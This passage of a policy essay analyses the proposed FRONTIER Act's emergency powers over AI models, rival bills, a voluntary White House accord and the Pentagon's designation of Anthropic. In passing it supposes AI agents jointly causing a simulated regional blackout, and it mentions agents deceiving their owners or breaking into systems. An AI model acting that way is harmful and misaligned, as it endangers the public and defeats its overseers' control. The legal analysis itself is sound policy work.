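Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, including inside the company that built it, if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A licence to sell would come too late for a model that is dangerous during development, but this power would not. An order would normally cover later versions of the model too, as well as new models trained largely on its output. It would work as follows:

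1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order, which binds the developer at once. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing that the evidence is adequate.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding and the reasons for it.
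4. The final order lapses after 90 days, so the two together last at most 135 days. The Secretary can renew the final order for 90 days at a time, but only on a fresh finding based on the facts at that moment.

On paper, this power is faster than any other emergency power against an unwilling company in the earlier cases. The DEA must give 30 days' notice before it lists a drug, and it must examine the drug's history of abuse. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order without any technical assessment. The word "imminent" limits the Secretary less than it appears to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm, so the Secretary could argue that any such chance that exists today is imminent.

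Violating an order under the FRONTIER Act could cost $10 million a day, and a manager who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. Except on certain constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. If the Secretary stopped a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, apparently no court could decide whether the order was justified. The Supreme Court accepted delayed review in *Touby*, but two justices thought it essential that a defendant could contest the order at a criminal trial. The Act does not clearly preserve that defence, so its limit on review is probably its weakest point in court.

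A longer-lasting order would be easier to challenge. The developer could contest a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, and the Secretary would have to withdraw an order once the danger had passed.

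### A hazard outside the list

Suppose Congress passes the bill, and two years later researchers discover the hazard from the first section, in which AI agents together black out a region in a simulation. As under the state laws, even a blackout that cost more than $1 billion would probably not fit any of the three listed kinds of risk. Where the bill sets no time, the table gives an estimate.

| Power | Could officials use it? | Time |
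|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | No, unless the agents deceived their owners or broke into a system | Days if it applied; otherwise a new statute |
| Incident report | No; researchers found the danger in a simulation, and nobody lost control | 72 hours if it applied |
| Extra assessment by a verifier | Probably, for the largest developers | Days to order, perhaps one to three months to complete |
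| New minimum requirement for frameworks | Only to deal with a listed risk | About one to four years |
| New kind of catastrophic risk | No | A new statute, 36 months in the gridlocked example |

The extra assessment is the best of these. The Under Secretary could demand one at any time to "monitor significant changes in risk", a phrase that does not mention the three listed kinds of risk. But if the verifier reported that the agents cooperate dangerously, the developer could reply that its legal duty covers only catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, and continue selling them.

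Officials might also approach the problem indirectly. Cyberattacks are a listed risk, and groups of agents could plausibly carry one out together, so the Under Secretary could require frameworks to include group tests for cyberattacks. The same tests might reveal the cooperation on the electricity market. This would work only if the office had thought of group tests beforehand, or could find good cause to skip notice and comment.

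Section 8 of the bill would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not stop an energy regulator from using its own law against the traders, but only because the blackout is not a catastrophic risk under the bill's definition. The regulator still could not order a developer to retrain its model unless its own statute gave it that power.

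Congress could fix most of this by deleting the list and keeping the numerical thresholds. If the bill defined a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, the Secretary could issue a provisional order within days of discovering one. Developers would face a wider and less predictable power, and they could reasonably argue that a simulation did not prove a material risk. But courts should find clear authority for the order in the text, whereas OSHA lost its COVID-19 rule because it lacked such authority. The list protects developers from uncertainty about the same hazards that a broad mandate is supposed to cover.

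### An office created in one sentence

The bill assigns the Under Secretary nearly everything except emergency orders, but it establishes the office only in a definition. As introduced, it authorises no money or special hiring, and the Under Secretary could charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set up the office, find experts and finish three rules.

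The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by the same two sponsors, would have authorised $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing part of the Commerce Department. It would also have let the centre pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July bill does not mention the centre. An authorisation only permits spending, so the draft's funding would still have needed a later vote.

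The best defence is that Congress could fund the work through another bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in late June the House science committee advanced a measure from Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it. But the FRONTIER Act gives its duties to a different office. Congress would have to pass both bills and then connect them, or the technical staff and the legal power would be in separate offices.

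The summer's intrusions added to the pressure to change the bill. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying in August to add language on containing models. Revisions to the bill on 19 November would cover near misses, allow corrective orders and give the office a Senate-confirmed head. A corrective order would be a step between a verifier's advice and a complete suspension. Senate confirmation would give the head more standing to resist a company or a cabinet secretary, though it could take up much of the 180 days. Four months after OpenAI's disclosure, legislators had still not changed the law.

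### How much the rival bills delegate

On the same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a set of federal safety requirements with civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording could cover the blackout, but the sponsors are still collecting comments and the final definition may be narrower. States could add stricter rules.

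Two other bills would give power to different departments. In July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would delegate one drastic remedy and require companies to build the means of carrying it out. A shutdown order is of little use if the developer has never tested how to shut the model down.

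Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would delegate investigation to the Energy Department and leave most of the policy to Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is meant to give Congress evidence from tests. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to start testing advanced systems, and developers that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, lists licensing, monitoring and a new agency among the possible recommendations in its generally favourable analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

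Under that design, the department would learn of hazards early, but protection would probably come late. If the department found a new hazard in month 4, it could include the hazard in its month 12 report, and Congress would then have to legislate. If that took 36 months, as in the gridlocked example, a binding measure would arrive about 44 months after the discovery. California's yearly recommendations have the same weakness.

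In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also wrote to the White House's AI task force to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyberattacks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The letter delegates no legal authority, so the task force would have to rely on the powers that agencies already have and on companies' consent.

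### The White House Accord

In late 2026, AI companies voluntarily agreed to hire auditors sooner than the FRONTIER Act would require. On 29 September, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year from enactment to hire a compliance auditor.

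The government therefore got a promise of audits about two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, and a date for them two months after that. No agency in the earlier cases wrote an ordinary regulation that fast. The order of the steps suggests some haste. The auditors are due by 31 December but the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so for the first few weeks the auditors may have no common standard to check companies against.

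The Accord is not binding, so a company can withdraw from it without breaking the law. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports warned the Senate in a letter that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Voluntary limits on mortgage lending failed in much the same way before 2008.

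But voluntary terms can help prepare for a law. If the six companies hire auditors in December, the Under Secretary of a future office could copy the audits that worked and write a rule faster. However, legislators could lose interest in a law because the most visible companies already seem to be complying. In either case, the audits will be useful evidence if the companies publish enough of them for outsiders to judge.

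### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The ability to act quickly is less attractive when the government uses a security power to win a dispute with a supplier. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1.

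The government's case is that an army can't depend on software whose maker might change or limit it. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Another argument is that elected officials, rather than a company, should decide how the country fights, and that a firm that dislikes the terms can choose not to sell to the military.

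Anthropic also won a ruling in August, when a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The Pentagon could have addressed most of its concern by buying from another supplier. If it could instead label a supplier a danger for asking for limits, other suppliers would learn not to ask for them. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

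This dispute points to a risk of broad emergency powers over AI. The official who decides that a model is dangerous may have other reasons to punish its developer. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would not have helped Anthropic, because it blocks other federal action only when that action is based on an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Pentagon cited supplier reliability.

The bill's emergency power is also open to misuse. A Secretary of Commerce who wanted to punish a company could stop its newest model for 45 days, which might do great damage in a market where rivals release new models every few months. The developer could go to court immediately to argue that the Act, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. It is unclear whether that exception covers a claim that a particular order was retaliation, though courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress has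 barred a constitutional claim altogether. Congress could allow a judge to review a provisional order within, say, five days while leaving it in force. This would barely delay the government's response and would remove much of the temptation to misuse the power.

### Who should decide, and about what

Sceptics of regulation conclude more broadly that Congress should not create such powers. The Cato Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics worry about abuse, uncertainty and cost. Cato complains that nobody knows what makes a model safe enough under the executive order on frontier AI, and the same complaint applies to the FRONTIER Act's balancing of benefits and risks. The designation of Anthropic strengthens the objection about abuse.

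The Pentagon's action against Anthropic also supports the best reply, because the Pentagon did not need an AI statute and could use older security laws written for other purposes. Without a law on dangerous models, a worried or hostile official will look for a power that roughly fits. A statute that names the ground for an order, makes the Secretary publish reasons and ends the order after 90 days could protect companies from abuse better than current law does. This argument fails if the new power merely adds to the old ones. Congress would therefore have to extend the exclusivity clause to restrictions that officials impose on other pretexts, which would be hard to draft without restricting the military's choices when it buys software.

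Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want more government control. In their letter, they ask that the government, rather than companies, set binding standards, and that independent evaluation be mandatory before companies deploy a model. A defined procedure before deployment would let a regulator wait for evidence without first proving harm, as the FDA could with thalidomide. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to file a report when they deploy a model, but it would not require them to get permission.

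The strongest reply is that officials don't yet know what the standards should require. The letter doesn't specify any requirements, and Congress could write tests into law that are obsolete within a year. Schuett and colleagues' argument for starting with principles applies here, but it assumes that regulators can judge what companies do, and an office without funding couldn't do that. The coalition could reasonably accept principles at first if Congress funded the staff to apply them.

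Another disagreement is over whether the law should cover models or companies. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan favour regulating companies, chosen by features such as their spending on AI research. A company's budget is harder to disguise than the compute behind one model, and much of the danger may come from how a company secures and uses its systems internally. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. It sorts developers by revenue and spending, but only after they have started training a model above 10^26 operations. The framework need cover only models above that threshold, so it would not have to cover a rich developer's smaller but dangerous model.

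A law that covers companies based on their budgets would miss a start-up that copies a dangerous capability cheaply, just as the present compute threshold would. A power to designate individual developers or models, like the European Commission's, would cover that case, but Congress would have to accept that it might reach companies that could not afford a long dispute.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, favour keeping the government's options open. This approach is appealing because information, staff and legal authority take years to build, while officials can leave an unneeded power unused. If an AI disaster is unlikely but would leave only weeks to respond, preparing early is a small burden for the protection it offers. Critics can reply that the Fed had such an option on mortgages for nearly 14 years, and borrowers gained little from it until the market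 had collapsed. The Pentagon dispute also suggests that officials may use their powers for purposes other than the intended ones. Deadlines and expiry dates reduce both problems, though each takes away some flexibility.

State laws are one of those options, and the June draft would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written. The FRONTIER Act's ban has no end date and covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, so California could probably continue the part of its lawsuit against OpenAI that rests on consumer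 law.

Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule, since fifty different reporting forms would take safety staff away from safety work. But if the federal office is late with its rules, New York could no longer use its power to require reports of new kinds of incidents, and no other state could step in. Federal bank regulators caused a similar gap before 2008, when they set aside state lending laws while the Fed had no general rule of its own. Congress could avoid repeating this by letting the state laws lapse only when the federal rules take effect, which would also give companies that want one national standard a reason to press the Under Secretary to act quickly.
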